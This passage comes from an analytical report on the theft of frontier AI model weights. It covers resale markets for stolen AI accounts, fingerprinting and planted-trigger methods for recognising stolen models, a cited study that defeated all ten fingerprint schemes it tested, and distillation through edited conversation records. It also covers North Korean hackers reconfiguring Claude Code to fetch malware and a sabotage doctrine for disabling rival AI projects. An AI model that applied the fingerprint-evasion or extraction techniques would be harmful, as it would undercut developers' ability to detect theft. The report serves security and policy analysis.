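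Leaking something valuable doesn't guarantee an income either. In August 2026, leakers published material from the unreleased video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* every day for a week. Kapko (2026), in *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet*, reports that they also issued a manifesto and a memecoin, a crypto token whose value depends on publicity. Security researchers recognised familiar extortion methods. But Bitquery's *A follow-up* traced the token's trading and found that automated traders, not the leakers, took the profits from its brief rise.

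### What criminals buy now

Criminals have a busy market in AI, mostly for stolen accounts. In Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026), an executive at the security company CrowdStrike says hackers have been reselling stolen logins since ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. An older count by the security firm eSentire, reported in TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*, found more than 400 accounts sold each day, some for as little as $15.

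Kasada reports that sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal markets it monitors rose from an average of six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026. The jump may partly reflect one large new seller, and Kasada has a reason to publicise it because it sells protection against this trade. Its *Q1 2026 Threat Intelligence Report* puts total sales at more than 564,000 stolen accounts for $1.2 million, or about $2 each. That $1.2 million would rent one server with eight B300s for about two and a half years.

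Accounts are cheap because stolen logins are plentiful. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data from 5,871 infected computers that criminals gave away on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. The data contained 561 Anthropic session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and 164 of these had not expired. It also contained 24 working keys for other AI services.

These accounts sell for far less than the use buyers can get from them is worth. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he had not authorised, and an organisation that was billed nearly $1 million. One stolen account can therefore provide computing power worth thousands of times its sale price before someone notices. A thief who steals weights has to pay for that computing power or steal it separately.

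Customers who want cheap or forbidden access are a much larger market than the criminal forums. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants spend their days reselling access to Claude and ChatGPT. Poison Claude, by contrast, had only 872 active users when Okta found the number on an exposed page. Qian's examples of transfer-station customers include students, professors and ordinary programmers.

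EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers it identified as breaking its rules provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Lenta.ru puts this at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. The estimate is only a rough guide to the size of the resale market because it includes customers who broke other rules and leaves out resale that Anthropic did not detect.

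| Product | Price | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen accounts (Kasada) | About $2 each | 564,000 in three months |
| Poison Claude (Okta) | 5 to 15% of the official price | 872 active users |
| Chinese transfer stations (Qian) | About 10% of the official price | Unknown |
| Access sold on the dark web (Hultquist) | As little as 3% of the official price | Unknown |

Demand for good models is plainly strong, even though anyone can download free ones. But the buyers want a working service at a low price, and they leave the chips and engineering to the developer. ReliaQuest, another security company, thinks criminals prefer to buy access because building a good hacking tool from a model is expensive and difficult, and the result is still unreliable. Hardly any of these customers could run a model's weights if someone offered to sell them.

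These prices are a poor guide to the value of a model that nobody can otherwise buy. Accounts are cheap because thousands of people have access that hackers can steal or resell. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, far fewer people had logins, and a login might have sold for much more than $2. Even then, a buyer could have looked for a dishonest or careless employee with access before paying for the weights.

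Banerjee's $100 million is most plausible for a model that a developer keeps entirely for its own researchers, because no customer has a login to sell or steal. But the thief would need to reach the right officials and prove that the model was real before the developer released something better.

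## How would a theft come to light, and what response would follow?

A cryptocurrency theft empties the victim's wallets, so the victim notices almost at once. A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its model and can serve customers as before, so it may not notice the theft for months. A government can't punish the thief until it learns of the theft.

### How the victim finds out

A Secret Service official quoted by the Justice Department said investigators identified and froze some of the Binance funds within minutes. Scripps News' *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026) reported the next day that a blockchain firm suspected North Korea. The thieves lost a large part of the haul because of this quick response but still made an enormous profit, so North Korea doesn't need its robberies to stay secret.

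A weight thief leaves traces only in records of who read the file and where data went. Terabytes of outgoing data are conspicuous only if someone is monitoring the traffic. *M-Trends 2025*, from the security company Mandiant, reports that intruders in the cases it investigated went unnoticed for a median of 11 days, and that 57 percent of victims first heard of the intrusion from outsiders. Those cases include ransomware attacks, whose operators announce themselves to get paid. Spies can stay hidden much longer. In September 2025, Google described hackers linked to China who had broken into American law firms and technology companies and gone undetected for 393 days on average.

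That is about 13 months, whereas the 2026 studies estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 10 months or less. A thief who stole a newly released model and stayed hidden for 13 months could exploit its entire lead over open-weight models before the developer learned of the theft.

A developer may also learn of a theft from outsiders. A would-be buyer might report the seller, as PepsiCo did when it was offered Coca-Cola's trade secrets, or an American intelligence agency might find the copy while spying on the thief. Even then, the public might not be told. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Other disclosure rules may apply, such as the American requirement that listed companies report breaches that matter to investors.

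### Recognising a model by its answers

If the thief lets other people use the model, the developer can test whether it is a copy. One method uses statistical fingerprints, which are slight differences in how models answer the same questions that show up over many questions. In *LLMmap* (2025), Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese trained a program to recognise these patterns. After eight questions, the program could identify with over 95 percent accuracy which of 42 model versions an application was using.

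*Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service is running a particular set of weights. The researchers sent the same prompts to the service and to their own copy of the weights, then tested whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77 percent of the time. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models were running something different from the weights Meta had published. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used fingerprints to catch resellers passing off one model as another.

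Even if a suspect service's answers match those of the developer's model, that doesn't prove theft, because the service may be a reseller forwarding questions to the developer's own service. The developer can check by sending the suspect service an unusual question and searching its own logs for it. If the question never arrives, the suspect service probably has its own copy of the model. A partial match is hard to interpret, because a model distilled from the original may also have picked up some of its habits.

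A planted trigger, such as Banerjee's secret phrase, gives clearer evidence. Anshul Nasery and colleagues tested a similar scheme in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025). They planted 24,576 secret questions and answers in a model with 8 billion parameters without making it less useful, and the planted answers survived ordinary further training.

Having many triggers helps because the thief's changes may erase some of them, and each question the developer asks may reveal one to the thief. Suppose an unrelated model gives a planted answer by chance 10 percent of the time, an intact copy gives it 90 percent of the time, and a heavily retrained copy gives it 50 percent of the time. The table shows how often each would be identified as the stolen model.

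| Test | Unrelated model | Intact copy | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7 of 10 answers match | 1 in 110,000 | 99% | 17% |
| At least 30 of 100 answers match | Under 1 in a million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

These figures assume that the thief isn't trying to defeat the test. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and a different group of colleagues considered a thief who is, and got around all ten recent schemes they tested while keeping the models useful. They knew how each scheme worked, which a thief might not, but a capable state would expect a developer to have planted a fingerprint.

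If the thief publishes the weights, anyone can study them. In 2024, Chinese researchers recognised their open-weight model MiniCPM in Llama3-V, a project by three developers, two of them Stanford students. Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, an ability the Chinese team had trained using images it had never published. The students apologised. A 2025 case was less clear. An anonymous group called HonestAGI compared statistical patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and found a correlation of 0.927, but Huawei denied having built Pangu Pro from Alibaba's model. MiniCPM and Qwen were both openly available, so neither case involved stolen weights, but they show that a developer with secret evidence can make a more convincing accusation than outsiders with a correlation.

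All these methods need either the file or the model's answers. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model on a closed network exposes neither to the developer. Some of the model's work may reach outsiders, such as a deceptive email or a program used in an attack, but investigators would struggle to tell whether the attacker had the weights or just an account. Watermarks are unlikely to help. Google's SynthID, for example, marks text by influencing the choice of each word as the model runs, and a thief who runs the weights with other software would leave that step out.

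### What secrecy costs the thief

Private use protects the thief only while the people involved keep quiet. If each person who knows about the theft independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that nobody does falls quickly as the group grows.

| People who know | Chance the secret lasts a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A government can give many people a stolen model without telling them where it came from. But the engineers and their managers have to know, and a user may notice that the model behaves like a famous American one. The resemblance isn't conclusive, since training a model on another model's answers sometimes makes it identify itself as the other one.

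The thief also has to hide the abilities it gains from the model. During the Second World War, Britain limited who could see decoded German messages and sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a target it already knew about, so that Germany would think the aircraft had found it. An intelligence service might similarly avoid using a software flaw that only one closed model could have found. It also couldn't offer the model to its country's businesses or ask outside engineers to fix a problem with it.

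Secrecy therefore lowers both V, the model's value to the thief, and q, the chance that someone identifies the thief. In the earlier example of a weight theft, the chance of success is 0.5, the attack costs $10 million and use costs $20 million. Suppose a government could get $150 million of value from wide use, with a 90 percent chance of identification, or $100 million from secret use, with a 10 percent chance. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, depends on R, the cost of the response.

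| Cost of the response | Wide use | Secret use |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 27 |
| 200 | −125 | 10 |

With a mild response, wide use and secret use are almost equally good choices. A harsh response makes wide use a very bad choice, but secret use remains worthwhile until R reaches 300. A threat of punishment may therefore persuade a state to hide a stolen model without deterring the theft. To deter secret use as well, the victim needs a better chance of discovering it.

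### How governments answered the Binance theft

The FBI named North Korea on October 31, two days after the theft, as Radcliffe reports. President Trump reacted mildly that day. The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026) quotes him as saying "I'm not concerned" and that if North Korea was responsible, "we'll talk to North Korea about it". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump remained open to meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. The president, at least, did not treat the largest cryptocurrency theft on record as a reason to refuse talks.

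A State Department spokesperson took a firmer line in The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026), asking governments to work together after the theft, enforce existing sanctions and consider coordinated sanctions of their own. South Korea's foreign ministry was reviewing possible cyber sanctions, but an official at the unification ministry, which handles relations with the North, said the government had not begun discussing them because the facts of the theft were still unclear.

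That disagreement predated the theft. According to Jung (2026), in *Policy rift emerges within Seoul over N. Korea sanctions*, it came to a head on October 1, when the foreign minister proposed new sanctions at a meeting of security officials. Some officials wanted to stay close to Washington, while others wanted to protect the chance of renewed dialogue with the North. The Binance theft strengthened the first group's case, but the government was still divided on November 9.

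On November 12, the Justice Department announced that it had court permission to seize over $1.2 billion of the Binance funds. Reddy (2026) reports in *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* that the department also acted against FaceStealer, a second North Korean campaign, which relied on deceiving people. Such seizures reduce what a thief can keep but don't punish anyone for trying.

North Korea's leaders showed no sign of alarm. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong, a senior official and Kim Jong Un's sister, called the American accusation a grave political provocation. She added that her country had "issues to reconsider in diverse aspects" because of American hostility. She may have been hinting that it could refuse talks.

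Other countries have little left to threaten North Korea with. The United Nations banned its exports of coal, textiles and seafood in 2017 and limited its imports of refined oil. Shortly before the Binance theft, the US Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on ten people and one entity for helping North Korean computer workers defraud American companies (*Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). That same week, 11 countries and the European Union issued a statement supporting sanctions, including new American, Australian and European ones. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that such pressure would not work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

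Governments can still put pressure on the foreigners North Korea relies on, including brokers, banks and the companies that employ its workers. They could also interfere with its hackers' computers or refuse the meeting Kim may want. China and Russia could do much more, since they are its main trading partners, but in 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. For North Korea, R is probably close to zero in most cases, even if the FBI identifies its hackers quickly.

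### The American response to distillation

China has much more to lose than North Korea. The nearest precedent for how the United States might respond if China stole weights is its response to distillation. The government was quick to respond verbally. In April 2026, shortly before Trump was due to visit Beijing, a White House memo accused groups, mainly Chinese, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) warned that the accusation could complicate the visit.

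The memo promised to share information with AI companies and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes two other steps that week. A House committee approved a bill that would require the government to identify the culprits within 180 days, publish a list of them and consider restricting their access to American technology. The bill would also allow the president to block their property. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese companies and sent Beijing a formal message.

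Penalties were slower to arrive. The main one under discussion was placement on the Entity List. Suppliers need a hard-to-get licence to sell American technology to companies on the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a committee of American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The administration held back because it didn't want to increase tensions with Beijing. By mid-October 2026, it had still not listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

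The list might not have achieved much. Just Security notes that the government had already added Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in January 2025. Z.ai still developed GLM-5.3, which is skilled at hacking. Within weeks of being listed, other Chinese companies had set up new subsidiaries to continue the restricted business.

AI companies' own defences seem to have done more. Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This evidence is thin, but it suggests a company can make copying harder even while its government hesitates.

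The most damaging measure was the November rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. The rule arose from a long campaign to close gaps in export controls, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, described it that way in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule still shows how much the United States can hurt Chinese AI companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, it expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year.

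A theft of weights would probably bring a stronger reaction than distillation. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's answers are trade secrets, but weights fit the usual definition well, because a company keeps them secret and profits from doing so. Breaking into a company's servers is also clearly a crime. But the United States would still have reasons for restraint, because China can limit exports of rare earths that American industry needs, and the two governments have been trying to improve relations. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Officials could use that channel to raise a theft privately, which might get a quicker answer but wouldn't damage the thief's reputation.

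### What a government could do about stolen weights

American law allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. An employee in California has reason to fear that penalty, but a hacker in Beijing or Pyongyang can avoid arrest by staying home, although an indictment makes foreign travel risky. In 2018, Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was trying to obtain aircraft engine secrets, and extradited him to the United States. A court sentenced him to 20 years, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

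Sanctions work best against a company with foreign customers and suppliers. If a Chinese company offered a stolen model to the public, the United States could cut off its supply of chips and ask other countries not to deal with it. Chip controls would also raise the cost of running the model for millions of people, but they would hardly affect an intelligence service that already has the one server it needs.

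A government could try to hack the thief and delete the stolen weights, but it would have to find every backup, including any on offline disks, and could never be sure it had succeeded. A stablecoin issuer, by contrast, can freeze stolen tokens without access to the thief's computers. Disrupting the computers that run the model would be more realistic than deleting every copy. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

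### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases its strategy on sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build AI capable of dominating it, or lose control of such a system. Because each state expects this from the others, none can safely race for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

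The threatened actions escalate in steps. A state begins by spying on its rival's AI projects. It may then secretly interfere with training, for example by damaging chips or spoiling a model, and later launch open cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems. As a last resort, it could bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

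Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt the nuclear comparison holds. A state can disperse and protect its computing power, so sabotage may fail, and an attack on its data centres could start the war that the strategy aims to prevent. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on spying. A state might miss a rival's breakthrough, or wrongly believe one has happened and attack for no reason. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks the threshold for attack is too vague and would be reached too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear deterrence has worked without perfect information or exact thresholds.

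MAIM is designed to stop a bid for dominance, and most weight thefts would fall far short of that. MAIM might apply if a country used a stolen model to make its own research several times faster. The victim could then threaten the data centres doing that research, which are large enough for satellites to see. A threat to bomb a country over eight chips that might be running a stolen model somewhere inside it would not be credible.

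The strategy may even encourage intrusions into AI companies, since a state can't know when to sabotage a rival without watching it closely. An agent who can monitor a company's progress from inside may also be able to copy its weights. A state that is behind might prefer stealing the model to destroying it, because theft ends the leader's monopoly and gives the thief a model to use. Hendrycks and his co-authors do want tighter protection for weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other groups that nobody can deter.

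### The developer's response

A developer that discovers a theft can act without waiting for its government. It can replace passwords and keys, limit who can read the weights, and search its network for the intruder. Banerjee suggests that, because of these measures, a thief may get only one chance.

If a developer detects each theft of model weights with probability d, and detection ends the thief's access, the thief can expect 1/d thefts from the same break-in. That is about 1.1 thefts at a 90 percent chance of detection and ten at a 10 percent chance. Ten thefts would let the thief replace each model as it becomes outdated.

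North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts nearly always come to light, yet it has carried out 100 of them because there are many exchanges to rob. Only a handful of companies have frontier models, and a confirmed theft from one should alert the rest, but they may not learn how the thief got in. Just Security says American AI companies shared little information about distillation in early 2026 because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

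The developer can also reduce the value of the stolen model. If it has not yet released the model, releasing it early gives everyone else access and helps other developers catch up sooner. Suppose that a thief takes a model six months before its planned release and that free models match it seven months after release. The thief's advantage would last 13 months. If that advantage is worth $10 million a month at first and declines evenly to zero, its total value would be $65 million. An immediate release would shorten the advantage to seven months and reduce its total value to $35 million.

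Early release would also give many more people access to a possibly dangerous model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking, and a theft would not have removed that concern. A developer could instead give more defenders access so they could fix software flaws before the thief used them. But either response could reveal to the thief that the developer knows about the theft.

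### How states have answered espionage

States have seldom punished each other heavily for spying. The table covers four of the most serious known intrusions into American networks.

| Intrusion | Suspected state | Time from discovery to official accusation | Public penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government personnel records, 2015 | China | No formal accusation at the time | None |
| SolarWinds software, 2020 | Russia | Four months | Sanctions, ten diplomats expelled |
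| Microsoft Exchange email servers, 2021 | China | Over four months | Joint condemnation with allies |
| Telephone companies, 2024 | China | Weeks | Sanctions on one Chinese company |

The theft of personnel records exposed private details of more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. James Clapper, then the head of American intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that the United States would have done the same. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the administration had dropped plans for further sanctions over the telephone intrusions to protect a trade truce. The Soviet Union faced few consequences even for stealing atomic bomb secrets in the 1940s, though the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for their part in the theft.

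The United States objects more strongly when a state steals secrets for its companies. In 2014, it charged five Chinese military officers with this kind of theft, but none has appeared in court. The following year, after the United States threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets over networks for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply by 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. US pressure may have helped, though China was also reorganising its military at the time.

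Stolen weights could fall on either side of this distinction. If China's intelligence service used a model for its own work, American officials might regard the theft as ordinary spying, however angry they were. If the service passed the weights to a Chinese AI company, American officials would have a much better case for punishment, and the company would be an obvious target.

In 2018, the United States accused Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker, of using secrets stolen from the American company Micron, and put it on the Entity List. American suppliers withdrew, and Jinhua's production stopped within months. An American judge acquitted the company in 2024. Jinhua was vulnerable because its factory depended on American machines and the engineers who maintained them, whereas an intelligence service could keep running a stolen model on chips it already owned.

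## Does North Korea have reasons of its own to steal model weights?

The base rate comes from North Korea's thefts, so it matters what the same hackers would want from an AI company. They already use AI to steal cryptocurrency, and a better model might help them steal more. But they can get most of that help without stealing weights, so intelligence work and trade with other states are stronger reasons to steal them.

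### More coins per hacker

Recorded Future argues that North Korea only needs a model that makes its existing operations 20 to 30 percent more productive, not the best one. Robbing an exchange takes a lot of labour because hackers have to research the staff, pose as recruiters to approach engineers one at a time, and then explore the company's network. Before the Bybit theft, they spent months targeting a single system administrator. A capable model could let a junior hacker do a senior hacker's work and shorten the planning by weeks.

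North Korea stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to a CrowdStrike estimate cited in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026). A 20 to 30 percent rise in output would add about $400 million to $600 million a year, or $133 million to $200 million in cash if the country keeps a third after laundering.

Recorded Future asserts the 20 to 30 percent without measuring it. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that AI has made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deception and writing malware. If AI halved the time for 40 percent of the work, each theft would take 80 percent as long and a team could carry out 25 percent more of them. Some of the work is hard to speed up, however. TRM Labs found that people acting for North Korea met employees of the trading platform Drift Protocol in person over several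 months before the $285 million theft from the platform in April 2026.

Recorded Future was also writing about access to models, not stolen weights. The table therefore includes only the output that stolen weights would add beyond a free model's. It assumes that North Korea steals $2 billion a year and keeps a third of it, and that the weights' advantage over a free model shrinks at a constant rate to zero over seven months.

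| Extra output compared with a free model | Cash if used at once | Cash after a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | $9.7 million | $3.2 million |
| 10 percentage points | $19.4 million | $6.3 million |
| 30 percentage points | $58.3 million | $19.0 million |

Suppose the weights cost $10 million to steal, with a 50 percent chance of success, and $2 million to run and staff for seven months. With no delay, the theft makes a profit only in the last row, where free models are no help. After a three-month delay, it loses money in every row.

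These averages may undervalue a better model, because a few huge thefts bring in most of the money. On the earlier middle estimate, the Binance theft would yield $690 million in cash. A model that raised the chance of one such theft by five percentage points would be worth about $35 million. North Korea might want the weights of a model that could do something no free model could, but it would have to know about that capability before stealing the weights.

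### What its hackers do with AI

The most detailed evidence concerns a fairly unskilled group that the security company Expel tracks as HexagonalRodent. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes how the group sends software developers fake job tests containing malware. The hackers used ChatGPT and the AI coding tool Cursor, and had American models check whether their malware was easy to spot. OpenAI told Expel that it had seen only limited use by a small number of accounts, and no novel capabilities.

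In the first three months of 2026, the group collected data on 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 developers' computers. The wallets held up to $12 million, but hardware devices protected many of them, and Hutchins could not establish how much the group stole. Labels in the malware suggest about 31 operators, so even the full $12 million would come to less than $400,000 each. Hutchins found the AI-written malware neither new nor especially good at avoiding detection, but it worked, partly because many victims used poorly protected personal computers.

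The evidence of AI use is much weaker for the largest thefts. In April, TRM Labs wrote that its analysts "have begun to speculate" about AI in North Korean reconnaissance and deception. They pointed to the precision of that month's thefts from Drift and another platform, KelpDAO, which totaled $577 million. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports a firmer view from TRM Labs, that the attackers appear to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that experts suspect the same of the Binance theft, but nobody has confirmed it. Skilled people with enough time could have planned these attacks without AI.

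North Korean hackers have also exploited their victims' AI tools. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a Google report from November on a group called MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The group got into cryptocurrency companies and changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that it downloaded malware when an employee started it.

AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) describes a finding by the South Korean security firm Genians that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, had set up software to run models on its own computers and search documents with them. Nobody has independently verified this. If it is true, Kimsuky can analyse stolen documents without showing them to an AI company. But the programs Genians named, such as Ollama, run models that anyone can download.

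### Chips and researchers

Little is known about North Korea's chips, and the available source is weak. *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, an article by Patrick on a cryptocurrency news site, cites a South Korean research institute's finding that North Korean scientists used a banned Nvidia card, the "GeForce RTX 2700". Nvidia has never sold a card with that name. The article probably means the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018 with 8 GB of memory. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory would take 195 of these cards.

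But published research doesn't show what the military owns. North Korea could easily afford better chips. The equivalent of eight B300s costs $1.6 million, less than 0.1 percent of what it stole in 2025. Getting them past export controls, or running them abroad through a front company, would be harder. Chinese intermediaries already launder much of its stolen cryptocurrency, so it has contacts who might help.

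According to Patrick, North Korean scientists have worked on recognising faces, tracking people and synthesising speech, often with methods suited to limited computing power. So the country has people who can build small models, though running a very large one takes different skills. It also has thousands of trained software workers in China, Russia and elsewhere. Gerut says they take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Some could probably learn to run a stolen model, but they might need months.

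### What attackers took when they reached AI companies

In a supply-chain attack, hackers tamper with software that other organisations install. Such attacks on AI software are useful evidence of motive because they can give the attackers access to many AI companies' systems at once. In 2026, two such attacks hit LiteLLM, a free program that lets developers use many companies' models through one interface.

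Recorded Future blames the first attack, on LiteLLM in March, on a group called TeamPCP, which it does not describe as North Korean. Hive Security, a blog summarising a Google report from May, also names TeamPCP and lists cloud logins and keys to AI services among the stolen data. An April alert from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) covers LiteLLM together with Safe{Wallet}, the software through which North Korea robbed Bybit. Their appearance in the same alert is poor evidence of a common attacker, and the attribution to TeamPCP is more specific. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that malicious versions of LiteLLM may have exposed the logins of more than 2,500 organisations.

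The second attack came in October, and nobody has publicly identified the attacker. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM exposed by mistake in May and failed to cancel. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (Socket, 2026) found that it stole cloud logins, developers' secrets and keys to AI services. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to, as someone would who wanted to use or resell that access.

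The attack on axios, a JavaScript library, has a clearer link to North Korea. In March 2026, hackers published versions of it containing malware that gave them remote control of computers. Google blamed UNC1069, another name for MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*. OpenAI said that a system it used to sign its Mac applications had run a malicious version, but that it had found no evidence that the hackers reached its users' data or its intellectual property.

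North Korean hackers have probably broken into other AI companies. Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* (2026) links a North Korean group to at least 20 likely victims in several industries, including AI. Naumaan and Rubio, researchers at the security company Proofpoint, write that North Korean campaigns against developers consistently seek cryptocurrency wallets, logins and the tokens that give programs access to online services.

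None of these accounts describes an attempt to copy a frontier model. This suggests that weights are not a priority for North Korea's money-seeking groups, but the evidence is limited. Most AI companies have no frontier weights to steal, and a stolen login may be the first step towards something else. Outsiders may also miss an attempt. If North Korea had tried to take the weights at five AI companies, and each attempt had a one in five chance of becoming public, there would still be a 33 percent chance that none of them had become public.

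### The cost of the hackers' time

A team that spends months breaking into an AI company can't spend those months robbing an exchange. This opportunity cost is highest for North Korea's best teams, which run only a few operations a year. After a $75 million freeze, the two April thefts left the hackers with $502 million, an average of about $251 million per theft. If North Korea keeps a third of that, a successful theft brings in about $84 million, and an attempt with a 50 percent chance of success is worth about $42 million.

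The table compares this with other uses of the same team's time, again assuming a 50 percent chance of success and ignoring the cost of the attack. The productivity row uses the ten-point gain and three-month delay from the earlier table. The low end of the barter row is $20 million, which is what each success would cost a state that did the job itself on RAND's OC4 budget. The high end is Banerjee's guess of $100 million. The ransom row assumes a $100 million demand, a 28 percent chance that the victim pays (the payment rate for ransomware), and that North Korea keeps a third of the money after laundering.

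| Use of the team's time | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| A theft like those of April 2026 | $42 million |
| An ordinary cryptocurrency theft ($39 million) | $6.5 million |
| Weights, to make later thefts more productive | $3.2 million |
| Weights, to barter with another state | $10 million to $50 million |
| Weights, to ransom to the developer | $4.7 million |

Barter is the only use in the table that could rival a large cryptocurrency theft, partly because North Korea wouldn't have to launder the oil or weapons technology it received. Russia is the most plausible partner. It has bought shells and missiles from North Korea for its war in Ukraine, so the two governments have more reason to trust each other than a thief and an unknown buyer would. China is a less likely partner because it has strong models and skilled hackers of its own, and would risk its trade talks with the United States.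 However, no trade in stolen weights has come to light, and Russia might prefer to use its own hackers. North Korea could also send Russia more shells in return for chips.

Demanding a ransom is less promising. American sanctions forbid companies to pay North Korea, so the hackers would have to pose as ordinary criminals, as some have done when extorting American hospitals. Prestige is an even weaker motive. North Korea denies the Binance theft, so it doesn't seem to want credit for its hacking. It could present a stolen model as its own achievement, but a modified free model would work almost as well, with less risk that an American company would recognise it.

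The value of stolen weights for military and intelligence work is harder to estimate. Kimsuky could use a stolen model to find software flaws or sort through foreign documents, and would need only one server to run it. Free models can already do much of the sorting, so the weights would mainly help with difficult hacking. A frontier model is also far too large to run on a drone or a missile.

The table's opportunity cost doesn't apply to everyone who might steal weights. Kimsuky mainly spies, so if it targeted an AI company instead, the regime would lose some intelligence but little cryptocurrency. A North Korean working at an AI company under a false name could look for the weights while still drawing a salary. Even the best cryptocurrency teams may have more time after the Binance theft, since their launderers could need months or years to process the coins they already have.

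## What does the public record of weight thefts show?

Investigators have tied North Korea to 100 cryptocurrency thefts since 2017. By contrast, the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. As of early December 2026, still no one had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. However, smaller models have leaked, and people have taken other secrets from the leading AI companies.

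### Weights that got out

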